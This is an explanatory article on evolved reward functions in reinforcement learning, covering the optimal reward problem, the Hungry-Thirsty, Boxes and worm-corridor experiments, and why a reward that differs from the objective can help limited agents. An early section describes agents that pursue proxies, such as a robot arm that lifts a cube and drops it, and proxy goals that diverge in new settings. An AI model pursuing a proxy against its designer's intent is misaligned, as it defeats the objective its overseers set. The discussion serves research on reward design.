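# Evolved reward functions that differ from the designer's objective: what they capture and whether they can be trusted

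## What is a reward function, and how can it differ from what the designer wants?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. The reward function produces this signal. It gives the agent a number at each step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behavior to make the total as large as possible. A person usually writes the reward function, but an evolved reward function comes from an automatic search. The search trains many agents on different candidate functions and keeps the functions whose agents do best by a separate score. The winning function often differs greatly from that score. It may capture something useful about the environments in which the search ran, and it may stop working as intended when those environments change.

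### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function and a discount factor. The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy maps each state to an action, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps is worth about 0.90 now, and one that arrives in a hundred steps is worth about 0.37.

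Reward measures how good a state is immediately, while the value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from that state in the long run. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that a state can have a low reward and a high value if it usually leads to states with high rewards. For example, an empty doorway on the only route to food gives the agent no reward, but an agent that has learned the route will value it highly.

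Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, shows how such estimates come about. The agent keeps a table Q with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. The update keeps most of the old estimate and moves it a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action now available. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and every entry starts at zero. The first meal, with a reward of 1, raises the entry for eating to 0.1. The next time the agent steps onto the food square, the entry for that step rises to about 0.01, although the step itself brought no reward. Over many visits, the entries for earlier steps along the route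 also rise, back to the doorway and beyond. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it acts at random so that it keeps trying alternatives.

The only outside information this update uses is the reward r and the new state, and no term in it represents what the designer hoped the agent would do.

### The objective, the reward and what the agent pursues

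What the designer wants, the reward the designer gives the agent, and what the trained agent ends up pursuing can therefore differ. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automatic methods for writing rewards, uses the example of a robot arm and a cube. The designer wants the arm to pick up the cube and hold it at a set height for two seconds. The reward is the sum of three terms, for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it. An arm trained on this sum may raise the cube to the right height and immediately drop it.

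The distinction has several names. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) follows Ortega and Maini in calling what the designer intends the "ideal specification" and what the designer implements the "design specification". The scheme comes from the AI company DeepMind and also includes a "revealed specification", which Analytics India Magazine describes as the system's behaviour.

A proxy reward is a reward function that differs from the designer's objective but should lead to it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off grass. She would also want it to avoid lava, but her reward leaves lava out because she expects only grass and dirt. On lava-free ground, her reward and her objective lead to the same behaviour, so testing there would not reveal a difference. If there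 is lava, the robot drives straight through it. A proxy reward can also be inferred instead of written by a person. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a designer only chooses between pairs of partial trajectories, and a choice model infers a reward function from those choices.

Even a correct reward does not fully determine what the agent will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes where reaching one particular object, such as a red cross, earned +1 and every other step earned −0.1. They then put each agent into mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. The training reward specified which object to choose in almost none of these pairs, but the choices followed a pattern. When Brown and Young gave each object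 a single score per agent, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs not used to fit them. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. When a second round of training rewarded a different object, preferences from the first round persisted. These were small networks in toy mazes, but the reward correctly picked out the red cross, and the agent could still learn to prefer crosses in general.

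*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "proxy goal" for a goal that leads to much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. If an agent is meant to find the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the corner, heading for the corner is a proxy goal. An agent can learn a proxy goal even when its reward matches the objective exactly. This is different from having a proxy reward, which departs from the objective before training begins.

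### The optimal reward problem

The lava example involves a mistake that a more careful designer would have avoided. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast it with an older problem in which the agent, rather than the designer, is limited. In that problem, the designer may know the objective perfectly and still give the agent a different reward on purpose. The problem comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). The paper observes that reinforcement learning algorithms work the same way whatever the source of the reward, so the theory doesn't explain where rewards come from or what makes a good one.

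Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but animals do not seek offspring as such. They seek sweet food, warmth, sex and play. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues noted that animals eagerly eat food that does nothing apparent for their bodily needs, and that taste preferences appear in early infancy. In their terms, a sweet taste is a reward that evolution has built in, and reproductive success is the fitness by which evolution selected it.

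The formal version has five ingredients:

- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and the way it represents its situation.
- R is the set of reward functions that the search may consider for this agent.
- E is the environment distribution, a collection of environments with their probabilities.
- h is a history, the full record of the agent learning and acting in one environment from its first step to its last.
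- F is the fitness function, which turns each history into a single number.

The optimal reward is then

r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} 𝔼[F(h)]

that is, the reward function in R under which agent A achieves the highest fitness on average. The average runs over environments drawn from E and over the chance events of each lifetime.

The optimal reward depends on the agent and the distribution of environments, so changing either may change which reward is best. The fitness function F does not include the agent's discount factor, so if fitness counts meals, a meal at the end of life counts as much as one at the start. The set of candidate rewards R includes the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent for fitness as it accrues, for instance with one unit per meal. The optimal reward can therefore never do worse on average than the fitness-based reward. In the 2009 experiments it did better, and in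 a simulated world where only eating raised fitness, the best reward also penalised thirst.

Because F scores whole histories, it can represent some objectives that a step-by-step reward cannot. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent a set of preferences over histories if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. Four are the classical conditions of expected-utility theory, such as transitivity. The fifth is that putting the same experience before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them by a fixed factor, but may not reverse it. "Take a different road on the second trip" breaks this condition, because the value of each road on the second trip depends on which road was taken on the first. A fitness function can score that objective directly, because the history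 contains both trips. Fitness functions also have limits, because the optimal reward maximises an average of F, and an objective that caps some other average can break the classical conditions as well. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the biological example of gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget.

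Recent papers still use the 2009 formula from Singh, Lewis and Barto, but they score the agent after training instead of over its whole lifetime. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) maximises the trained agent's fitness, and *RDA* (2026) scores how well the final policy matches a written or filmed instruction. Singh, Lewis and Barto also counted the early period when the agent performs poorly, so a reward function could score higher by making the agent learn faster, even if every candidate led to the same final behaviour.

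### Two nested loops

Finding r* takes one search inside another. To evaluate a single candidate reward, Singh and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Draw an environment from the distribution.
2. Start a new agent, with a Q-table of random values close to zero.
3. Let it live out its lifetime, updating the table at every step with the candidate reward.
4. Compute the fitness of the resulting history.
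5. Repeat in further environments and average the scores.

They ran this procedure over a coarse grid of learning rates and exploration rates, and credited each reward with its best average.

The inner loop is learning within a lifetime, which changes the agent's behaviour but not its reward function. The outer loop searches across lifetimes, changing the reward function based on fitness scores that the agents never receive. What an agent learns is discarded at the end of its lifetime, so only the reward function carries information to the next.

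Searching for a reward function this way takes a lot of computation. The original experiments tried every candidate on a list, and one list held 54,000 reward functions. Singh and colleagues averaged each candidate's results over 200 environments, with lifetimes of at least 10,000 steps. That comes to about 100 billion simulated steps for a world of 36 squares, not counting any repeats for different learning settings.

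An evolutionary search tests only some of the possible reward functions. It starts with a population of candidates, often random ones, and measures the fitness of each by running agents through the inner loop. It keeps the high-scoring candidates as parents and discards most of the others (selection). It then creates the next generation by altering a number or a term in one parent (mutation) or by joining parts of two (crossover). After many generations, the population tends to contain reward functions far better than any in the first, but it isn't guaranteed to contain the best possible one. The candidates can be lists of numbers or, as in the genetic programming of Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), short programs. More recent systems keep this scheme but create new candidates differently. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes Eureka, in which a language model writes eight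 reward functions, the system trains a policy under each, and the model revises the best one based on the results.

The formula literally describes the task in an engineered search, but it is an idealisation of biological evolution. Hamidi and Deacon point out that genetic drift and relaxed selection also shape organisms, and that organisms tend to adapt well enough to get by rather than as well as possible.

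### What the reward encodes and what the value function encodes

Singh and colleagues hypothesize that the two loops capture different things. The optimal reward will capture regularities that hold across the environments, and how those environments interact with the agent's own structure, which is also the same in every lifetime. The value function will capture what is particular to the agent's current environment.

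The first half follows from averaging across environments. Suppose food lies in a different corner in each environment. A bonus for the north-east corner helps an agent whose food is there but misleads the others, so it adds little or nothing to fitness on average. A bonus for something that helps everywhere raises fitness in every lifetime, so the search keeps it. The value function starts from scratch in each lifetime and can fit a single environment. For a fruit-eating animal, the taste for sugar would belong to the reward function, and knowledge of which tree is bearing fruit this month would belong to the value function.

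The 2009 experiments agree with the hypothesis, but their set-up made one part of that agreement almost inevitable. The reward functions took as input only features such as hunger, thirst and whether a box was open, never the agent's position, so no candidate could have rewarded a particular corner. The absence of location from the winning rewards therefore follows from the set-up as much as from the search. The search did determine which of the permitted features to reward, and by how much.

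*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) later searched a wider range of reward functions, using a gradient method instead of exhaustive search. The method adjusts the reward in whatever direction raises the task reward over the agent's whole lifetime. In one experiment, an agent had to fetch a key, worth nothing in itself, before it could open any of three boxes. The contents changed from lifetime to lifetime: A could be good or bad, B was never good, and C was never bad. Agents that learned from the task's own reward never learned to open a box, while those that learned from the searched reward came close to the best possible strategy, because that reward had come to reflect the need for the key, which held in every lifetime. In a simpler version without the key, the searched reward also discouraged visits to B throughout.

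This supports the half of the hypothesis about the reward, but the half about the value function needs a qualification. The reward function of Zheng and colleagues was a neural network with memory that took the agent's entire history so far as input. In the version without the key, it led the agent to try A and C in the first episodes and then return to whichever had turned out better. The better choice is specific to one lifetime, and the hypothesis assigns such facts to the value function. This division between reward and value function holds for a reward that depends only on the current state, but a reward with memory can take over part of what the agent would otherwise have to learn.

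## Why can an agent do better with a reward that is not the objective?

In the 2009 experiments, where the objective was for agents to eat as much as possible, agents rewarded only for meals ate less than agents whose reward also depended on thirst, or on whether a box was open. The agents had too little time to learn, or could not see or plan far enough, and the extra terms in the reward partly made up for these limits.

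### The Hungry-Thirsty experiment

The Hungry-Thirsty world is a 6-by-6 grid. Barriers with gaps divide it into four 3-by-3 areas. One corner always has food and another always has water. Singh and colleagues picked these corners at random for each environment and kept them fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps.

The rules about food and water are the same in every environment. Eating makes the agent not hungry for one step, and each such step adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the eat action fails whenever the agent is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, or after about ten steps on average, so an agent that stays beside the food soon cannot eat.

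The agent learned by Q-learning, with a table that distinguished its position, its hunger and its thirst. The reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, which makes four situations. Singh and colleagues gave each situation a value between −1 and 1 and tried 3,240 combinations. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The large rewards are for eating. The 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry probably matters little, because the agent is in that state only if thirst returns in the same step as a meal. The top row matters more, because the agent is hungry most of the time. In that row, the reward is −0.05 for a step when the agent is thirsty and −0.01 for a step when it is not, so the penalty for thirst is 0.04.

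Singh and colleagues grouped the reward functions by the size of their thirst penalty and recorded the highest average fitness in each group. Every reward function that beat the best meals-only reward had a positive thirst penalty. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties around that value did better than no penalty.

The penalty probably helps because the agent learns sooner that water is useful. With a meals-only reward, a drink earns nothing until the agent has crossed the grid and eaten, and Q-learning then passes the meal's value back along the route only gradually. With the penalty, the agent is better off as soon as it drinks, so it can learn the way to the water before it learns how water relates to food.

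Too large a reward for not being thirsty has the opposite effect. If an agent earned 0.5 for every step it was not thirsty, even while hungry, it could stand at the water, drink at every step and collect almost 0.5 each time, so it would gain little from leaving to find food. Some of the 3,240 reward functions produced agents that spent far more time not thirsty than the best agent did, but these agents ate too rarely to score well.

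The experiment also compared two kinds of meals-only reward. One gave a positive value for a meal and zero otherwise, and it did very poorly. The other could give a small negative value to every step without a meal, and it did much better. Both express the same preference for meals, and adding a constant to every reward does not change which behaviour is best in an endless life. But it does change how a Q-learner explores, so one reward can suit the learner better even when neither depends on thirst. The table starts with values near zero, so if every ordinary step has a negative reward, the entries for actions the agent has tried fall below the entries for those it hasn't, and it tries those next. At γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.01 from every reward has the same effect as starting every entry 1 higher.

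### The Boxes experiment

In a second world on the same grid, food comes in two boxes, placed in two random corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, and the food escapes, so the agent must eat on the step right after opening it. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds one to fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on the state of both boxes.

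They ran the experiment under two conditions. In one, boxes contained food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could gain any fitness in the first half of its life. The 2010 journal article by Singh and colleagues lists the best reward for each condition:

| Agent's situation | Food throughout | Food only in second half |
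|---|---|---|
| Not hungry, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In the right-hand column, a hungry agent loses 0.01 at each step when a box is half-open and 0.05 at every other step, so opening boxes is the best thing it can do while there is no food. During the first 10,000 steps, it learns where the boxes are, how to reach them and how to open them. When food appears, it has almost nothing left to learn, and its fitness rises at a nearly constant rate from then on. An agent with the best meals-only reward has no reason to prefer one action to another for the first half of its life. It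 only starts to learn that boxes lead to food after step 10,000, and its rate of eating climbs slowly.

The best reward also changed how the agents ate. Agents that used it ran back and forth between the two boxes, while those with the meals-only reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that running would be better in most environments. A box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter. As with thirst, a reward could go too far. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat the food.

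### A planner that cannot see its food

These results might reflect a weakness of Q-learning, which learns slowly, so Singh and colleagues tested a model-based agent in their 2010 article. A model-based agent learns to predict what each action will do, then plans with those predictions. This one counted how often each action had led from one situation to another, and at every step it computed the best policy for its current model.

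The world was a 3 by 3 grid in which each row was a dead-end corridor, with a worm at the far end of one corridor. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The agent could see the worm only when they were on the same square. To search well, it needed to remember which corridors it had checked since its last meal, but its model treated the current observation as the complete state of the world.

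The reward was a weighted sum of two features:

r(s, a) = β₁ · [1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0] + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in situation s. If β₂ is positive, the agent earns more for doing things it hasn't done recently. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, averaged across 200 environments, the agents ate as follows:

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten |
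|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent acts at random) | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| Meals only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 409 |

With the meals-only reward, the planner did far worse than an agent moving at random. After the planner ate in one place, its model predicted that food could be there again, so it kept returning to the empty spot. More planning could not help, because the planning was already complete and the model was wrong. The best reward made repetition unattractive enough to outweigh the false prediction, so the agent went through the corridors one after another, even though its model was just as wrong as before.

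A better agent would not have needed this reward. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) repeated the experiment with runs of 200,000 steps and added an agent that kept track of where the worm could still be. This agent ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps. The limited planner ate about 75 with the best reward found by the search and almost none with the meals-only reward, while an agent that moved randomly ate 6. With the best reward, the limited planner therefore ate roughly two thirds as many worms as the better agent, without any memory added to its model.

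### Why an unlimited agent needs only the objective

As a general explanation, Sorg and colleagues propose that a reward that differs from the objective helps because it compensates for the agent's limits, so an agent without limits would gain nothing from it.

Suppose an agent in the Hungry-Thirsty world knows the rules and the probability of each layout, and can calculate the consequences of every course of action. It doesn't know which corner has the water, but it can work out that meals will stop without water, so it looks for water, drinks and goes to eat. Water has a high value for this agent even though it brings no reward. The agent doesn't need a bonus for exploring either, because its calculation already includes the steps a search takes and the meals it makes possible. A thirst penalty could not increase the number of meals, and would reduce it if the penalty were large enough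 to draw the agent away from the food too early.

The argument can be put formally. Let J(r, θ) be the expected fitness of an agent with reward function r and design θ, where θ stands for everything else about the agent, such as its learning algorithm, its memory and how far ahead it plans. Let r_O be the objective written as a reward, Θ the set of designs that the designer can afford to run, and Θ* the set of all possible designs. R is again the set of candidate rewards. Then

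max_{θ ∈ Θ} J(r_O, θ) ≤ max_{r ∈ R, θ ∈ Θ} J(r, θ) ≤ max_{θ ∈ Θ*} J(r_O, θ)

The left-hand term is the highest expected fitness a limited agent can reach when it pursues the objective directly. The middle term is the highest it can reach when the designer may also choose its reward, and this can't be lower because R includes r_O. The right-hand term is the highest expected fitness an agent without limits can reach. Whatever reward an agent has, its behaviour is a rule that assigns actions to histories. The unlimited agent already follows the rule with the highest expected fitness, so no choice of reward can beat it.

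The two inequalities follow from the definitions, but it takes evidence to show that the left-hand one is often strict, meaning that changing the reward improves an agent with limited resources. Sorg and colleagues support this claim with examples, each of which uses one fixed agent design instead of searching for the best design those resources allow. The experiments therefore show that a different reward helped particular learners, but not that it helped more than the same effort spent on a better learning algorithm would have.

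Economists have made a similar argument about people. Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue that a creature with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants, but one without that understanding can do better if it also values intermediate things such as food and sex. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, recounts their example of snakes. Many people remain afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. Although the fear looks irrational, people are poor at telling snakes apart, and anyone who tests a belief that a snake is harmless may die if the belief is wrong.

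### Which reward offsets which limit

The Q-learner in the Boxes experiment would learn to eat well from a reward given only for eating if it had enough time in an unchanging world, but its lifetime was generally too short. The rewards for drinking and for opening boxes shortened the part of its life in which it ate little.

A reward that differs from the objective can help an agent that plans only a few steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues returned to the three corridors, but now let the agent see the worm and limited how far ahead it could plan. From the most distant square, reaching and eating the worm took eight steps. If an agent plans three steps ahead and is seven steps away, none of its plans include eating the worm. All actions look equally good, so it picks one at random. A reward for doing what it hasn't done recently keeps it moving through the grid until the worm is close enough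 to plan for.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0, the agent could not use any reward and moved at random. At depth 8 and above, the meals-only reward already gave the best possible behaviour. In between, the reward found by the search helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. This is the most direct evidence for their explanation, because the task stayed the same and the benefit disappeared once the agent could plan far enough ahead.

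Game-playing programs usually deal with a short horizon by estimating how good the position is at the end of each line of play they examine. Sorg shows that a suitable reward can do whatever such an estimate does. In tests that included the board game Othello, several kinds of planner also played better with rewards found by search than with estimates found by search.

**Rare or uninformative reward.** Some objectives give the agent almost no information until it has succeeded. Sorg's example is chess, where a reward for winning comes once per game, and an extra reward for capturing the opponent's queen lets the agent learn sooner. Sorg and colleagues tested a standard problem of this kind, the Acrobot, an arm with two joints and a motor at only one of them. The agent has to swing the tip of the arm above a line, and the objective subtracts one for every step until it succeeds, so all unsuccessful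 steps score the same. The best reward their search found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, which distinguishes a swing that almost reaches the line from one that barely moves. It reduced the number of steps needed for 50 successful swings at every setting except the one where the agent's value function was too coarse to make use of the height. Sorg and colleagues included the Acrobot because they had built all the other worlds themselves to expose a particular limit.

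**Poor exploration.** An agent that explores by taking occasional random actions is slow to find anything far away. Zheng and colleagues tested their searched rewards in empty rooms with an invisible goal, whose position stayed fixed for a lifetime of 200 episodes and then changed. The searched reward drew agents towards places they had not visited until they found the goal, then stopped encouraging exploration because there was only one goal to find. Agents learned faster with it than with the task reward alone or with a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, which kept pulling them away from the goal after they had found it.

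A different reward can steer an agent away from places where its model is wrong. In another world that Sorg and colleagues built, a dark room covered two squares on the way to the food, and the agent could not tell which square it was in. When rewarded only for eating, the agent repeatedly entered the room and came out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward found by the search included a heavy penalty for being where the model had recently predicted poorly. With that reward, the agent took the longer way around the room and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps instead of 14. The best route that avoids the room yields only slightly more.

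These rewards differ in how long the agent needs them. Potential-based shaping, a well-known way to help a slow learner, adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, where Φ is any score attached to states. Because the agent gains when it moves to a higher score and loses when it moves back, the added rewards do not change which policy is best. For a Q-learner, they have the same effect as starting the Q-table with different values, and this effect fades as the agent learns.

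Shaping can therefore speed up learning for an agent that would reach the best policy anyway. Singh and colleagues point out that this isn't enough in their experiments. In the Boxes world, a shaping reward for opening boxes might fade during the 10,000 steps without food, before opening boxes had become useful. The worm-hunting planner has a more serious problem, because the best policy under its own model is to keep going back to the wrong place. It needs a reward that permanently changes which policy is best.

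### One task, several best rewards

If a good reward compensates for an agent's limits, agents with different limits should need different rewards for the same task. Sorg tested this in Fish-or-Bait, a 6 by 6 grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1.0. Eating worms is easy because the agent only has to find them and stay there. To eat a fish, it must pick up a worm, carry it across the grid without eating it, and use it as bait.

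Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. A Q-learner needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For shorter lifetimes, the best reward gave a small positive value to worms and nothing to fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it gave worms a large positive value and fish a large negative value, which reverses the designer's preference. An agent could learn to fish in that time, but would not live long enough afterwards to make up for the worms it had missed while learning. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward strongly favoured fish and penalised worms, so that the agent would not eat its bait.

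Agents that used the designer's own values, shifted by whichever constant worked best, did not benefit from fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. Agents that explored more by acting at random were more likely to eat the worm on the way, and the best reward for them switched to favouring fish only at longer lifetimes. The grid and the value of each catch were the same in all these cases. A reward that penalises fish may be right for an agent that lives 20,000 steps but would be bad for the same agent if it lived twice as long.

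A searched reward does not always depend so strongly on the agent. Zheng and colleagues searched for a reward using agents that learned by an actor-critic method, which adjusts the policy directly and uses a value function to judge its actions. The reward also helped Q-learning agents. It still worked when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down in the agent's controls. Policies transferred directly from earlier training did poorly after the swap, although one transfer method had done better than the searched reward with the original controls. Both kinds of learner started from nothing and had to learn within one lifetime which objects were good, so they may have shared the limits that the reward compensated for.

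A designer who changes the agent may therefore have to search for its reward again, and trying thousands of candidates each time takes a lot of computation. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime, in small steps that increase the objective. The computation at each step is proportional to what the agent already uses for planning, so a designer can fit the reward to one agent without first running thousands of others.

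## How can an evolved reward come to encode a corridor that every route crosses?

A reward function can reward a particular place only if the agent's position is one of its inputs. Singh and colleagues left position out so that they could test every candidate reward function. With the 36 squares included, the Hungry-Thirsty world would have 144 situations instead of four. Even with only two possible reward values for each situation, there would be about 10⁴³ candidates.

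An evolutionary search does not need the full list. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) evolved reward functions for the Hungry-Thirsty world in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) gives early results, including some for rewards that could depend on position.

### Reward functions as small programs

Niekum and colleagues used PushGP, a genetic programming system that evolves programs in a language called Push. In *Genetic Programming with Push*, Spector describes Push as a language for programs that evolve, with very simple syntax. Instructions pass data to each other on stacks. Each instruction takes the numbers it needs from the top of a stack and puts its result back there.

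A short reward program could read:

thirsty, −0.04, multiply, hungry, −0.01, multiply, add

Suppose "thirsty" and "hungry" stand for 1 when true and 0 when false. If both are true, the first three items leave −0.04 on the stack, the next three put −0.01 on top of it, and "add" replaces the two numbers with −0.05. If the agent is hungry but not thirsty, the result is −0.01. The exhaustive search of 2009 chose the same two values for a hungry agent.

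A mutation might change −0.04 to −0.037, which was not on the 2009 list. Another might replace "hungry" with "x", the agent's horizontal position, making the reward depend on where the agent is. In Push, an instruction does nothing if the stack holds too few numbers for it, so programs nearly always still run after a random change.

Food can be in any of the four corners and water in any of the other three, which makes 12 placements. The search scores a program by how much its agents eat across these placements. William Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that Niekum and colleagues added the program's output to the usual reward, so the program itself did not have to evolve to reward eating.

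Some placements are much easier than others. Dabney and Barto, who used the same world in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (2010), warn that one agent may do better than another only because it got easier placements. They therefore tested all their reward functions on an identical set of placements.

### What the evolved programs achieved

In the first version, a program received only hunger and thirst, the same two inputs as in the exhaustive search. The best evolved program led to higher fitness than the best reward from 2009. Niekum attributes this to the evolved program being able to use any number instead of a few fixed values.

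In the second version, the program also received the agent's x and y position. Evolution was slower at first because there were many more possible programs. From about the tenth generation, the best program with four inputs was ahead of the best with two, though its final advantage was slight.

Niekum then added two or four "distractor" inputs, which were random whole numbers from 0 to 4 unrelated to the world. Evolution slowed relatively little, so the search could apparently learn to ignore useless inputs. That makes the small gain from position more informative. If programs that use random numbers tend to lose out, a program that uses position and does better probably benefits from it. But Niekum does not say what the program did with the position, so the result does not show which places it rewarded, if any.

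Position may have helped so little for several reasons. The agent's Q-table already includes position, so the agent learns the way to food and water in its particular environment without help from the reward. Position in the reward can only add information that holds across placements, such as where the gaps in the walls are. An agent that lives for tens of thousands of steps learns about the gaps anyway, and knowing about them sooner saves it only a small part of its life.

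In their journal article, Niekum and colleagues identify three kinds of problem in which searching for rewards may be particularly useful: those with a range of different environments, those where the environment changes while the agent is alive, and those where agents have short lifetimes. According to Langdon's summary, the improvement was statistically significant but seemed slight in a fixed world, and was larger when the world changed or the agents were short-lived. We would expect this if evolved rewards mainly speed up learning, because an agent with a short life spends more of it learning, and an agent in a changing world has to learn again after each change.

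### Where the corridor example comes from

Niekum writes that an evolved reward function captures the "most salient common features" of the environments, but does not name any. *Evolution of reward functions for reinforcement learning* (Niekum, Spector and Barto, 2011), a short summary of the same work, mentions only faster or more effective learning in its abstract.

In a footnote to their 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues describe a trained agent that had learned to go up and down the corridor between food and water, which were both in the right half of the grid. It left the corridor only when it took a random exploratory action, so it had little experience of the left half, and its policy there was mostly random. The agent's reward function did not include position and could not have favored a corridor, so the agent must have learned about the corridor from its own environment.

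Neither Niekum's conference paper nor the 2009 paper reports an evolved reward for being in a corridor. The corridor that every route crosses is therefore a hypothetical example of what such a search could find.

The map used in these experiments has no corridor that every route crosses. Dabney and Barto list the shortest distances between its six pairs of corners as 5, 5, 7, 10, 10 and 15 steps. The average is about 8.7, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' statement that the walk between two boxes takes fewer than ten steps on average.

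We can infer from these distances how the four rooms connect. On a 6 by 6 grid, any path between two corners on the same side has an odd number of steps, and any path between opposite corners has an even number. The two distances of 10 are therefore between opposite corners, and the distances of 5, 5, 7 and 15 are between corners on the same side. If the wall between two neighboring rooms has a gap, their corners are 5, 7 or 9 steps apart, depending on where the gap is. The two corners 15 steps apart must be in rooms separated by a solid wall, so the agent has to go around through the other two rooms.

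The rooms therefore form a chain, A–B–C–D, with three gaps. The middle gap, between B and C, is on the route in the 8 of 12 placements that put food in one half of the chain and water in the other. Each of the other two gaps is on the route in 6. No gap or square can be on every route, because a trip between the corners of A and B stays within those two rooms and never meets a trip between the corners of C and D.

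### Why selection keeps a bonus for the center

A simpler map does have a place that every route crosses. Four arms, each three steps long, run north, east, south and west from a central square. Food is at the end of one arm and water at the end of another, so there are again 12 placements. The end of the north arm has food in 3 of them, water in 3, and nothing in 6. The center is on the route between food and water in all 12.

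Suppose an agent has just had its first drink and doesn't know where the food is. For simplicity, assume it walks straight to the end of any arm it enters, then wanders at random until it is back at the center. A random walk takes n² steps on average to get out of a dead end of length n, so leaving an arm of length 3 takes 9 steps. At the center, the agent picks an arm it has not tried. On average, it visits one wrong arm before it finds the food. It therefore needs 9 steps to leave the water, 3 to enter the wrong arm, 9 to get out and 3 to reach the food, or 24 in total.

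A small bonus for being at the end of the north arm makes the agent try that arm first. If the food is there, the agent needs only 12 steps. If the water is there, the bonus changes nothing, because the agent starts from that arm. If neither is there, the agent always wastes 12 steps on the north arm and then chooses between the other two, so it needs 30 steps on average.

A small bonus for the center, by contrast, teaches the agent the way back from each arm it has tried. Each time the agent reaches the center, Q-learning raises the value of the steps that led there, so the agent learns these routes after a few visits. If we assume for simplicity that it has learned the way back from every arm, leaving an arm takes 3 steps instead of 9, and the average search takes 12 steps.

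| Placement | Number of placements | Steps with no bonus | Steps with north bonus | Steps with center bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food in the north arm | 3 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Water in the north arm | 3 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Neither in the north arm | 6 | 24 | 30 | 12 |
| Average over all 12 | | 24 | 24 | 12 |

The north bonus saves 12 steps in 3 placements and adds 6 steps in 6 placements, so on average it makes no difference to the search for food. Once the agent knows where the food and water are, the bonus does harm, because it can still draw the agent into an empty north arm, and each visit wastes 6 steps. When food or water is in the north arm, the agent goes there anyway, so the bonus brings no later gain to offset the wasted steps. A reward program with a north bonus will therefore tend to score worse than the same program without it, and selection will tend to remove it.

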